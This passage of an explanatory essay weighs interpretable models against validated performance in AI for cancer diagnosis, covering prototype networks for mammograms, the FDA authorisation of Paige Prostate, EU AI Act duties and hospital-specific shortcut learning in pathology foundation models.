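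A name also does not guarantee that g detects the finding. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) used post-hoc methods to trace the predicted concepts back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there. Rudin's doubts about post-hoc methods apply to this evidence too.

Concept labels are a practical obstacle because they are harder to obtain than labels for the final class (*Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2025). The gap is especially large for biopsy slides, where a pathologist would have to mark the findings tile by tile.

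### Prototype networks and IAIA-BL

A prototype network compares parts of a new image with parts of stored training images and adds up the weighted similarities. The original design, ProtoPNet, classified birds, for example by matching a bird's head to the head of a sparrow in a training image. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, including Rudin, adapted it to breast masses on mammograms in *IAIA-BL* (2021).

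IAIA-BL first classifies the edge of the mass, called its margin, as circumscribed (clearly defined), indistinct (blurred) or spiculated (with spikes radiating outwards). Spiculated margins are commonly associated with invasive cancer. A radiologist has to locate the mass beforehand. A convolutional network turns the cropped image into a 14 × 14 grid, with 512 numbers in each cell, and the program compares every cell with 11 prototypes. Each prototype is the list of numbers for a patch of a real training image. If d is the squared distance between a cell and a prototype, their similarity is:

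s = log[(d + 1) / (d + ε)]

The constant ε is tiny and prevents division by zero. A distance of 0.01 gives a similarity of about 4.6, a distance of 1 gives 0.69, and a distance of 10 gives 0.1. For each prototype, the program averages the nine highest similarities in the grid. It then combines the 11 averages into one score for each type of margin, and the three scores into a malignancy score:

malignancy = −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

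The program converts the malignancy score to a probability by subtracting 155, dividing by 100 and applying the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−t). If the margin scores are −10 for circumscribed, −5 for indistinct and 20 for spiculated, the malignancy score is 160 + 50 + 120 = 330 and the probability is about 85%. Swapping the circumscribed and spiculated scores lowers the probability to below 1%.

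A radiologist can inspect and question these weights, but a weight that is easy to read can still be interpreted in different ways. Barnett and colleagues take the −10 to mean that an indistinct margin suggests a benign mass, while a later description of the same model says that indistinct margins moderately increase the likelihood of cancer. Both interpretations can be defended from the formula, because an indistinct margin lowers the score, but by less than a circumscribed one.

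The first attempt, with unmodified ProtoPNet, was accurate on the validation images but relied on regions without relevant medical information. Barnett and colleagues therefore had a radiologist mark the informative parts of the margin on a small number of images, and added a loss term that penalized prototypes for matching anything outside them. They also trained the malignancy weights separately, after the rest of the model, so the cancer labels could not influence the margin scores.

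On test images from Duke, 94% of the area that IAIA-BL's prototypes matched most strongly lay within the mass, compared with 51% for ProtoPNet and 45% for Grad-CAM applied to VGG-16, an ordinary convolutional network. The comparison favours IAIA-BL because its training penalised matches outside the marked areas. Only 41% of its strongest matches fell on the parts of the margin that the radiologist considered relevant.

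### Testing IAIA-BL at other institutions

Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, tested the Duke models on images from Emory University and from iCAD, a company that sells mammography software. All but two of the 449 iCAD masses were malignant, so the AUC for malignancy there is not very informative. The Emory set had 103 images, 27 of which showed cancer. For the last two columns below, the researchers chose each model's threshold so that the model missed fewer than 20% of the cancers at Duke.

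| Model | Malignancy AUC, Duke | Malignancy AUC, Emory | Cancer images flagged, Emory | Benign images flagged, Emory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAIA-BL | 0.84 | 0.74 | 26 of 27 | 65 of 76 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.88 | 0.69 | 22 of 27 | 41 of 76 |
| VGG-16 (opaque) | 0.88 | 0.80 | 26 of 27 | 43 of 76 |

The AUC fell for all three models, by 0.12 on average. The samples were small, and each model's confidence intervals for the two sites overlapped, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. Even so, readable steps did not guarantee that a model would perform as well at Emory as at Duke. Using its threshold from Duke, IAIA-BL caught as many cancers at Emory as VGG-16 did but raised 22 more false alarms.

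IAIA-BL's performance fell more on its intermediate step, classifying margins, than on its final step, predicting malignancy. Its AUC for classifying margins fell from 0.95 at Duke to 0.63 at Emory, and for indistinct margins it was 0.50, no better than chance. Some of this fall may come from the labels, because one radiologist labelled all the Duke margins, several labelled those at Emory, and radiologists often disagree about margins. Biopsies confirmed the cancer diagnoses, so the malignancy results are more reliable.

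The strongest matches still fell almost entirely within the marked region at Emory and 92% within it at iCAD. Moffett and colleagues conclude that the surrounding tissue did not cause the model's errors, although looser boxes around the Emory masses made a high score easier to achieve. The patients, scanners and image processing also differed. About 80% of the Duke test images came from GE machines, while all the Emory images came from Hologic machines.

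### Similarity to a network and to a doctor

A scanner can change the texture of the mass itself, and the heatmap would still point to the right place. IAIA-BL compares two image patches by the distance between two lists of 512 numbers that a radiologist cannot interpret. She sees only the patches and has to assume that the network matched them for the reasons she would.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested that assumption with ProtoPNet and bird photographs. They first added noise too faint for people to notice. The network still named the right species but matched a prototype of a bird's head to another bird's belly. In a second experiment, they applied JPEG compression to the training images of half the species, to mimic a dataset collected from different sources. When they showed the network uncompressed photographs of those species,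 the similarity scores fell sharply, although the birds looked the same to a person. The network had been matching compression traces as well as the birds' appearance, and its explanations did not show this.

A hospital signature could affect a mammogram or slide in the same way. Hoffmann and colleagues consider the problem more serious in medical imaging, where people are less able to spot an absurd match than in pictures of birds. The Emory results fit this explanation but do not establish it.

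Defenders of prototypes have several replies. Hoffmann and colleagues themselves describe their paper as a call for caution, and they found that training on altered images made the matches more robust but the network somewhat less accurate. Barnett and colleagues restrict matches to the areas a radiologist has marked, and experts can delete prototypes that show nothing medically relevant. PIP-Net, a later design, aims to bring the network's measure of similarity closer to human perception. The radiologist's markings exclude misleading background but don't control which property of the tissue the network compares. Training on altered images addresses that problem more directly, provided the alterations resemble the differences between hospitals.

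### Whether interpretability costs accuracy

Rudin argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate, partly on the basis of what she calls the Rashomon set, all the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one on a given dataset. Because the data are finite, she expects this set to be large and varied in many fields, and a large set probably contains an interpretable model. She doesn't claim this proves that such a model exists, and she acknowledges that one can be hard to find. Models that perform equally well on one dataset may differ on another. ProtoPNet and VGG-16 both had an AUC of 0.88 for malignancy at Duke, but 0.69 and 0.80, respectively, at Emory.

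Her claim is strongest for tables of meaningful measurements. Caruana and colleagues compared models on two hospital datasets that included blood results:

| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The last two models combine many decision trees and are hard to interpret. The additive model matched or beat them, while logistic regression, the simplest of the four, did worse at predicting readmission. Neither task was cancer detection, and the comparison dates from 2015.

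For mammograms, the evidence is less clear. IAIA-BL classified margins as well as VGG-16 in the original Duke test, but its AUC for malignancy was 0.84, against 0.87 for VGG-16 and 0.91 for radiologists. The test had only 75 cases, too few to establish a difference between the networks. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2024) compared three prototype networks with three opaque ones on public datasets from several countries. The prototype networks were competitive in accuracy and better at locating abnormalities.

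Pathak and colleagues also examined whether the prototypes were readable. They checked, for example, whether a prototype's closest matches fell on a known abnormality and whether they all showed the same kind. A prototype that responds to both masses and calcium deposits cannot be clearly named. They judged the prototypes "not yet sufficient" in relevance, purity and variety, and warned that a network with poor prototypes is no better than a black box. Their results therefore show that prototype networks can compete on accuracy, but not that a network with properly readable prototypes would do equally well.

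None of these comparisons involves biopsy slides or blood tests for cancer. Slides are a harder test of Rudin's claim than blood tests, because an interpretable model would first have to turn the image into findings that a pathologist recognises.

Her proposed rule would also require someone to decide which models count as interpretable. *No silver bullet* (2023) objects that the term has no rigorous definition, and Rudin agrees that no single definition could cover every field. A regulator could accept a short additive model without much dispute, but would have to decide whether IAIA-BL qualifies, because its weights are readable but its measure of similarity is not.

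*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* (2021) argues instead that interpretable models cannot adequately represent many real problems. It cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin's rule would allow an opaque model if it were measurably more accurate, so on that point the two sides disagree mainly about how often such a model is needed. They disagree more deeply about cases like the asthma rule, where the model correctly predicts the recorded outcomes but would harm patients if a hospital acted on it.

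## The view that tested performance matters more than explanation

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. The philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors can likewise use a diagnostic network without knowing how it reaches its answers, if careful tests show that it finds more cancers than the alternatives.

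His argument draws on medicine's poor record with explanations, including two that seemed plausible until they were tested. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. Many people also expected high doses of vitamins to prevent cancer. But when researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took them had more cancer and more deaths, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

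London adds that doctors' own judgement is often opaque. A pathologist may recognise a pattern before she can describe it, and the reasons she gives afterwards may not be what led her to the diagnosis. She can, however, point to nuclei that a colleague can examine.

London also reads the asthma case differently from Caruana. The model correctly predicted who would die under usual care, but nobody had shown that it could decide who should go home. London wants developers to state the exact decision a model should support and then test it on that decision. Such a test would expose the fault, but perhaps only after a trial had sent some asthma patients home, whereas a doctor who read the rule could spot the fault without putting anyone at risk.

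### Reliability without transparency

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a more formal argument. If a second program draws a heatmap to show how a diagnostic network works, the doctor needs a reason to believe that the heatmap represents the network correctly. The second program is usually as hard to inspect as the first, and a third program to explain the second would raise the same problem. This is a good argument against heatmaps that doctors take on trust. It is weaker against experiments like those of Kim and colleagues, who switched off features and counted how many results changed, and it barely applies to a short additive model, which needs no second program to explain it.

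Durán and Jongsma's alternative is computational reliabilism, the view that a doctor is justified in believing a result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of this can come from comparing outputs with known answers, from checking that results are not artefacts of the model's design, from the model's record in earlier use, and from expert judgement. Some of this evidence is specific to the place where it was gathered. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

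They are less consistent about transparency. They present computational reliabilism as not requiring it, but later add it to the list of evidence and call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

They also deny that reliability settles what a doctor should do. If an algorithm reliably detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby, some doctors will think it safer to give antibiotics at once, while others will think it safer to wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Similarly, a pathologist who trusts the 0.97 still has to choose between ordering another stain, asking a colleague and changing her report.

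Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, make a more practical case. They describe how current explanation methods can fail and mislead decisions about individual patients. Until suitable methods exist, Ghassemi and colleagues recommend rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations, and they caution against making explainability a requirement for clinical use. (Internal validation tests a model on new cases from the institutions that supplied its training data.)

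Better explanation methods could therefore change their conclusion. Such methods would matter less to London, who thinks that medicine must rely on testing wherever its knowledge of causes is incomplete. Durán and Jongsma would first ask for evidence that the new methods were reliable.

A poor explanation may also be worse than none. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic and colleagues warn that explanations produced after the fact give users the false impression that they understand the network better. They call this "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*. A pathologist might trust the 0.97 more, for example, because a fluent explanation came with it.

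### Objections to the drug comparison

Aspirin has the same chemistry in every hospital, but a neural network's inputs change with scanners, stains and patients. A good test result can therefore become outdated even if the network's weights stay fixed.

Regularly auditing the software against confirmed diagnoses, which is the usual reply, is a slow way to detect a decline in performance. If sensitivity falls from 95% to 90% at a hospital that confirms 20 cancers a month, the software misses about two a month instead of one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the hospital needs about 150 confirmed cancers, which takes seven or eight months. It also has to learn of the missed cancers from some other source. Staff can notice a shift in the colours of the images much sooner, but this does not show whether the diagnoses have become less accurate.

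An average can also hide poor performance in some patients. An overall sensitivity of 95% could mean 97% in nine-tenths of patients and 77% in the rest. Developers can report results for each group, but they need enough patients in every group and have to think of the right groups. An explanation may not reveal the weak group either, because the network might use the same features in everyone but find them less often in some.

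Some critics think patients are owed reasons, however well the software performs in tests. A man deciding whether to have his prostate removed may want more than a success rate. Durán and Jongsma reply that his doctor must be able to explain what the options mean for him, and that this does not require explaining the algorithm. They think software threatens a patient's autonomy when it offers only one treatment, and suggest that it rank several, along with their risks and side effects.

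Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons to fear such algorithms. They first distinguish being justified in believing a result from being justified in acting on it. Durán and Jongsma had already accepted this distinction, so the dispute is mainly about how much reliability achieves if something else must justify the action. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma list the gap between belief and action among the worries that several commentators shared.

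A patient who is told the software's test results can learn that it wrongly flags about 6 in 100 benign slides, but not whether his slide is one of them. If a pathologist has confirmed the cancer under the microscope, she can give him her own reasons for the diagnosis. The case for demanding reasons from the network is therefore strongest when nobody confirms its result. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, similarly finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

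### The authorisation of Paige Prostate

In September 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised Paige Prostate, which it described as the first AI software designed to mark the area of a prostate biopsy image most likely to contain cancer. The pathologist examines the whole slide and reaches a diagnosis before turning the software on. The software then either reports the slide as not suspicious or marks a single point for her to look at again. It gives no reason and no Gleason grade, and she remains responsible for the diagnosis.

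The FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN200080)*, reproduced online by the consultancy Innolitics, presents the evidence. Paige first tested the software alone on 728 slides, each from a different patient. It found 294 of 311 cancers (94.5%) and correctly identified 392 of 417 benign slides as benign (94.0%). A cancer marked in the wrong place counted as a miss. Nearly half the cancers were no more than 0.5 mm across, so the test was harder than routine work.

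The software correctly classified as benign 96.7% of the benign slides prepared at the hospital that had supplied its training labels, but 91.9% of those prepared elsewhere. The FDA's summary attributes the false alarms to blur from uneven tissue thickness, pen marks and other artefacts. Paige had trained the network on images from a Leica scanner and tested it on images from a single Philips scanner, so the test covered one change of equipment but could not show how the software would perform on another hospital's scanner. In a smaller check with three scanners, all at the original hospital, the software classified all 35 cancer slides correctly every time, but did so for only 30 of the 36 benign slides.

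The main study tested whether the software helped pathologists. Sixteen of them, including two prostate specialists, read 527 slides, of which 171 showed cancer. They read each slide without the software and then immediately with it. They could answer "cancer", "no cancer" or "defer", meaning they would ask for more stains, further sections or another opinion.

| Average number of slides per pathologist | Without software | With software |
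|---|---|---|
| Cancer slides called cancer | 129.3 | 137.1 |
| Cancer slides deferred | 23.8 | 28.5 |
| Cancer slides called benign | 18.0 | 5.4 |
| Benign slides called cancer | 8.2 | 6.3 |
| Benign slides deferred | 32.9 | 31.1 |
| Benign slides called benign | 314.9 | 318.6 |

The analysis counted a deferral as a positive result. Average sensitivity rose from 89.5% to 96.8%, a gain of 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 11.4). Specificity rose by 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant. If only a definite diagnosis of cancer counts as positive, the gain in sensitivity was 4.6 points, from 75.6% to 80.2%. Most of the cancers that the software helped pathologists catch moved from "no cancer" to "defer". This is still useful because a deferred slide gets further attention, which a slide called benign may not.

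The gain also varied widely between readers, from 0.6 to 24 points, and was greatest for the pathologist who had missed the most cancers unaided. It averaged 8.0 points for the generalists and 2.9 for the two specialists.

The pathologists had already looked at each slide once before they read it with the software. No group looked twice without the software, so the study cannot separate the effect of the marked point from the effect of looking again. In its summary, the FDA expects the benefit per patient to be "substantially lower than 7.3%", for two reasons. The pathologists had no access to the extra stains they would order in practice when in doubt. The study also counted slides, whereas a patient often has 12 to 14 samples, and cancer missed in one may be obvious in another. It did not measure the effect on patients' final diagnoses, treatment or survival.

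Some patient groups were too small for a useful test. In the test of the software alone, only 26 of the cancer slides came from Black patients. Even if the software had found all 26 cancers, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would have extended down to about 87%.

*Clinical Validation of Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Pathology Diagnosis Demonstrates Significant Gains* (2023) describes a study with 18 pathologists and 610 slides. The FDA's analysis left out 83 of those slides because they came from patients who had already contributed one. MedTech Dive cites an independent test on 1,876 slides, in which the software had a sensitivity of 97.7% and a specificity of 99.3% but handled poor-quality slides badly.

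The FDA also set conditions for later products of the same type. Developers must train on slides prepared in different ways, test across several scanners, report results for relevant patient groups and describe when the software may fail. They must also describe the algorithm, but these conditions do not require them to explain individual results. Developers can bring a later product to market by showing its "substantial equivalence" to one already authorised.

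### US clearances in 2026

Several recent clearances cover tasks other than finding cancer. ArteraAI Breast, which the FDA cleared in May 2026, predicts whether an early breast cancer will spread to distant parts of the body. According to HealthDay's *FDA Clears ArteraAI Breast for Breast Cancer Risk Stratification* (2026), the evidence included 12,000 patients from six phase 3 trials. The software classed 68% of patients as low-risk, and an estimated 95% of those patients were free of distant spread after ten years. These predictions were tested against what happened to patients, which is a firmer standard than a pathologist's opinion. The figures show that the score separates patients by risk, but they do not show that patients do better when doctors use it to choose treatment.

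OptraSCAN announced clearance of a scanner with software that analyses HER2, a protein doctors test for when choosing breast cancer treatment, but its announcement gives no accuracy figures. Leica Biosystems (2026) received clearance for AI that checks the quality of slide images. Such checks might detect the kind of blur that caused some of Paige Prostate's false alarms.

A clearance for Proscia (2026) addresses the problem of changing equipment more directly. It includes a predetermined change control plan, which lets the company validate its slide-viewing platform with more scanners, image formats and displays without applying to the FDA each time. The platform displays slides and does not diagnose cancer. A similar plan for a diagnostic network would have to show that the network remained accurate on each new scanner.

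### What EU law asks for

The EU's AI Act puts more weight on explanation. Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and known limitations and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups. Only "where applicable" must they describe features that help to explain an output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, and disregard or override its results.

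Neither article prescribes heatmaps or models that are interpretable by design, and the wording allows two readings. A developer could argue that clear instructions and thorough test results are enough for a pathologist to interpret a score of 0.97. A supporter of explanation could reply that the pathologist cannot oversee a result properly if she has no idea what produced it.

In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for systems that count as high-risk because they fall under the product safety laws listed in Annex I. Those laws include the EU's regulations on medical devices and diagnostic tests, so the later date applies to cancer-detection software that needs an outside assessment under either regulation.

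The same division limits the right to an explanation. Article 86 entitles people to a clear account of the part an AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them, but only if the system is listed in Annex III. The list includes software for triaging emergency patients but not software for reading biopsies, so a man whose prostate cancer was found with biopsy-reading software would have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of its role.

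## What networks learn from biopsy slides

Test results can justify relying on a network only if the test would expose a shortcut. Suppose two hospitals each send a developer 500 biopsy slides, and cancer appears in 450 (90%) of Hospital A's slides but only 50 (10%) of Hospital B's. A network that learned only to tell the two laboratories' stains apart could label every slide from A "cancer" and every slide from B "no cancer". It would label 450 slides from each hospital correctly, or 90% of the total. If each hospital later sent equal numbers of cancerous and benign slides, the same network would label only half of them correctly.

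The developer can detect this shortcut without new data by calculating results separately for each hospital. At A the network calls all 50 benign slides cancer, at B it misses all 50 cancers, and its AUC within either hospital is 0.5. Holding back a random fifth of the patients as a test set would not reveal the problem, because the test set would have the same mix and the network would again score about 90%. Comparing results within each hospital works only because both hospitals sent both kinds of slide. If A had sent only cancers and B only benign tissue, the developer could not tell from the collection whether the network was recognizing the stain or the disease.

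Real networks probably use both tissue and signature, so they fail less completely than this one. How badly they fail depends on how strong the signature is in the feature vectors and how much the final classifier relies on it.

### Hospital signatures in foundation models

In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) point out that pre-training without labels rewards a network for capturing whatever recurs in the images, so the network learns patterns specific to individual hospitals along with the biology.

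To measure these signatures, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, ran 2,000 tiles from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public American collection, through ten public foundation models. The tiles covered cancers of five organs and came from five contributing centres. They trained one logistic regression to predict the cancer from a tile's feature vector and another to predict the centre. With vectors from Phikon-v2, they identified the centre for 99.3% of tiles and the cancer for 83.0%. With Virchow2, the figures were 95.7% and 78.6%. The comparison is a little unfair to the models because every tile carries its laboratory's stain, but some contain too little tissue structure to identify the cancer.

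A centre's signature in the feature vector does no harm unless a classifier uses it. De Jong and colleagues tested whether this happens with a simple classifier that gives each tile the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours, the tiles with the most similar vectors. When the classifier was wrong, they checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from. They limited this check to breast and colon cancer, for which they had tiles from all five centres. If the centre played no part, about a fifth of the misleading neighbours should have come from the tile's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did. These could not have been other tiles from the same slide, because they showed a different cancer.

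This is good evidence that the signature caused errors in a nearest-neighbour classifier. The evidence is weaker for logistic regression, which can learn to give little weight to the numbers that carry the signature. The tiles that logistic regression got wrong tended to be those that the nearest-neighbour classifier got wrong because of the centre, but some tiles may be hard for both.

A larger benchmark, PathoROB, appeared in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that led the work, it has around 100,000 tiles from 34 medical centres and 28 biological classes, such as types of tissue or cancer. The researchers tested 20 foundation models and could identify a tile's hospital from its feature vector with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because the tile came from a hospital that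 the model associated with healthy tissue. This is the error we would expect from the two-hospital example, though one case cannot show how often it happens.

Some of PathoROB's creators work at Aignostics, the company behind Atlas 2. Atlas 2's developers cite PathoROB scores as evidence that their model is robust. The benchmark's data and code are public, so other groups can check such claims, and several have.

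### Two robustness indices

Both de Jong and colleagues and the creators of PathoROB summarise a model in a number called the robustness index, but they calculate it differently. Suppose a tile's 50 nearest neighbours divide as follows:

| | Same hospital | Other hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Same cancer | 25 | 5 |
| Different cancer | 15 | 5 |

De Jong and colleagues divide the number of neighbours with the same cancer by the number from the same hospital:

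(25 + 5) / (25 + 15) = 0.75

PathoROB uses only the neighbours that match the tile in one respect and differ in the other. It divides those with the same cancer from another hospital by the total of both kinds:

5 / (5 + 15) = 0.25

Both teams add up the counts over all tiles before dividing. De Jong's index has no upper limit, and a value of 1 means that the cancer and the hospital have equal influence. Random feature vectors would also score about 1 on de Jong's tiles, because the five cancers and the five hospitals happen to divide them into groups of the same sizes. PathoROB's index runs from 0 to 1, and the two influences are equal at 0.5. The 25 neighbours that match in both cancer and hospital pull de Jong's index towards 1 but don't affect PathoROB's, so PathoROB separates the models more sharply.

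In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) measured the PathoROB scores below before trying to improve the models. Camelyon, one of PathoROB's datasets, contains tiles of tumour and normal tissue from the lymph nodes of breast cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals.

| Model | De Jong's index | PathoROB, average of three datasets | PathoROB, Camelyon only |
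|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.02 |

Virchow2 was the only model to score above 1 in de Jong's test. For Phikon-v2 on Camelyon, nearly all the neighbours that PathoROB counts came from the same hospital as the tile but had a different diagnosis, although its 0.74 alone might suggest that the model is moderately robust.

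Grisi and colleagues object that PathoROB's index can use only a small part of the data. It leaves out a tile if none of the tile's nearest neighbours is of a kind that it counts. On Camelyon, where they used 11 neighbours per tile, only 10–46% of the tiles contributed, depending on the model, so two models' scores may be based on different tiles. They propose a measure that includes every tile. For each tile, it compares the average distance to the five nearest tiles of the same tissue type from other hospitals with the average distance to the five nearest tiles of the other type from its own hospital. The result is negative if the tiles from its own hospital are closer.

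By this measure, the typical Camelyon tile was closer to its own tissue type in 13 of 20 pathology models and closer to its own hospital in the other seven. The share of tiles with a zero or negative result ranged from 9% for GenBio-PathFM to 99% for Hibou-L. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with PathoROB's, so the objection matters more for comparisons between similar models than for the overall ranking. The models did better on the benchmark's other datasets. Only one placed the typical TCGA tile closer to its own hospital, and none did so for oesophageal cancer. In every model, however, the worst tenth of tiles were still closer to their own hospital.

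Grisi and colleagues also tested DINOv2-B, which was trained on ordinary photographs instead of tissue. On Camelyon, its features were less dominated by the hospital a slide came from than those of 11 of the 20 pathology models, though it was slightly worse than all 20 at telling tumour from normal tissue. Training on slides evidently teaches a network about tissue, but in many models it also strengthens the hospital signature. A conventional accuracy test would not have revealed this, because every pathology model gave a balanced accuracy of at least 0.93 on the same task.

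### Signatures of individual slides

Even slides from the same hospital differ in thickness, staining and the patient's own tissue. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) examined how this affects Gleason grading, using nine prostate slides from nine patients, all from Radboud in the Netherlands. The slides were divided into tiles labelled benign or with a Gleason pattern. Seven foundation models converted the tiles into vectors, which a nearest-neighbour classifier used to predict the labels. Accuracy was 72–80% when the training and test tiles came from the same slide, but fell to 47–60% when the classifier trained on eight slides and graded the ninth. The slide a tile came from could also be predicted from its vector with 81–90% accuracy, where chance is 11%.

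Ebbert and Della Corte interpret the fall of 20 to 27 percentage points as a sign that the models encode the individual slide. Part of the fall occurs because the mix of patterns varies from slide to slide, and a classifier that trains on part of a slide also learns which pattern is most common there. According to their tile counts, always answering with a slide's most common pattern would be right for about 55% of tiles on average, compared with about 46% for always answering "pattern 4", the most common pattern on the other eight slides. This difference accounts for up to 9 points of the fall. The weakest models, at 47% on a new slide, did barely better than always answering "pattern 4" without using the image. Pattern 4 glands may also look different from one patient to another, and a classifier could hardly learn this real biological variation from eight slides.

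HistoEncoder had the strongest slide signature and was also the most accurate model on new slides. It was trained specifically on prostate tissue and may have learned more features of every kind, including useful ones. So a strong signature does not by itself make a model inaccurate, although nine slides are too few to rank models.

Slide signatures explain why data leakage is so damaging in pathology. Ebbert and Della Corte cite a study by Bussola and colleagues, who found that putting tiles from the same patient in both the training and validation sets can inflate performance estimates by up to 41%.

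### When the shortcut is biological

A network can also rely on a real feature of the tumour that often accompanies the one it is meant to detect. Many developers train networks to predict a tumour's mutations from an ordinary stained slide, which would be cheaper and faster than a genetic test. In bowel cancer, one target is a mutation in the gene BRAF. This mutation often occurs with microsatellite instability (MSI), an accumulation of errors in short repeated stretches of DNA caused by faulty DNA repair. Tumours with MSI often look distinctive, with pools of mucus and many lymphocytes among the cancer cells.

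BRAF mutations and microsatellite instability (MSI) are biologically linked. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, the most common BRAF mutation often drives a type of tumour development in which chemical tags called methyl groups build up across the DNA and silence genes. This often silences a gene needed for DNA repair, and its loss leads to MSI.

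Suppose 150 of 1,000 patients have MSI, and a BRAF mutation is present in 75 of them and in 50 of the other 850. A network that recognises only MSI would flag those 150 patients, including 75 of the 125 with the mutation. Its sensitivity for the mutation would be 60%, its specificity 91% and its AUC about 0.76, even though it cannot detect the mutation itself. Among only the patients with MSI, or only those without it, its AUC would be 0.5.

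Muhammad Dawood and colleagues at the University of Warwick looked for this pattern in a study published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in March 2026. The study included 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026). The researchers divided the patients into subgroups by tumour grade, total number of mutations and other molecular features. When they tested the networks within each subgroup, accuracy often fell substantially. They also used permutation tests to examine how far the predictions depended on related biomarkers. For BRAF in bowel cancer, they concluded that the networks used the mutation's link with MSI instead of a signal specific to the mutation.

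According to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, the networks scored just over 80% on certain biomarker tasks, compared with about 75% for the grade that a pathologist already assigns. The networks therefore added about five percentage points on those tasks. Comparing their scores with chance instead would make their contribution look far larger.

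Relying on MSI to predict BRAF mutations can harm patients because the two call for different treatments. Doctors often use immunotherapy to treat advanced bowel cancer that has MSI, while certain drugs target the mutant BRAF protein. In The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'*, Dawood and colleagues say a model that cannot distinguish MSI from BRAF mutations "lacks clinical utility", even if its overall AUC is high.

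An earlier study from Kather's group in Dresden supports the finding, but the group interprets it differently. Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, trained a network on 731 patients to predict many genetic changes at once and tested it on 645 patients from other cohorts. The AUC for BRAF was 0.78. Among patients without MSI, AUCs for the mutations that usually occur with MSI were only 0.60–0.70, so the network had learned only a little about these mutations beyond the appearance of MSI. Training it without MSI as a target hardly changed the BRAF results, as expected, because the tumours still looked the same.

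Gustav and colleagues describe the shared appearance as "an integrated phenotype rather than a confounder". This is reasonable, because the appearance belongs to the tumour and, unlike a stain, does not change with the laboratory. But a biological feature can still mislead the network about a patient who has a BRAF mutation without MSI. External validation might not expose the error, because BRAF mutations and MSI occur together at other hospitals too. The asthma rule in the pneumonia data would have passed a test at another hospital for a similar reason.

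The two groups have similar views on how such networks should be used in practice. Gustav and colleagues propose using them to decide which patients need further testing. Dawood and colleagues accept this kind of triage as a possible use but reject the networks as replacements for molecular tests. Both groups want results for subgroups as well as for all patients together.

Gustav and colleagues also examined whether their network relied on the background of the slide. In 25 cases, Grad-CAM heatmaps mostly highlighted tumour. Most of the slides had a pathologist's pen marks on them, but the heatmaps rarely highlighted the marks. This makes it less likely that the network depended on them, though heatmaps are of little use for judging whether it relied on the stain.

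### Differences between groups of patients

A network may also be less accurate for some groups of patients. In a December 2025 study of 20 types of cancer, Kun-Hsing Yu's group at Harvard Medical School compared the performance of pathology models by patients' self-reported race, gender and age. They found significant differences in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. For example, the models were less accurate at distinguishing types of lung cancer in African American patients and in men.

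Having few training slides from a group is an obvious cause, but the researchers sometimes found a difference even when the groups had similar numbers of slides. Some cancers are more common in certain groups, so a network that can infer a patient's group from the tissue may use it as a clue to the diagnosis, just as the network in the two-hospital example uses the stain.

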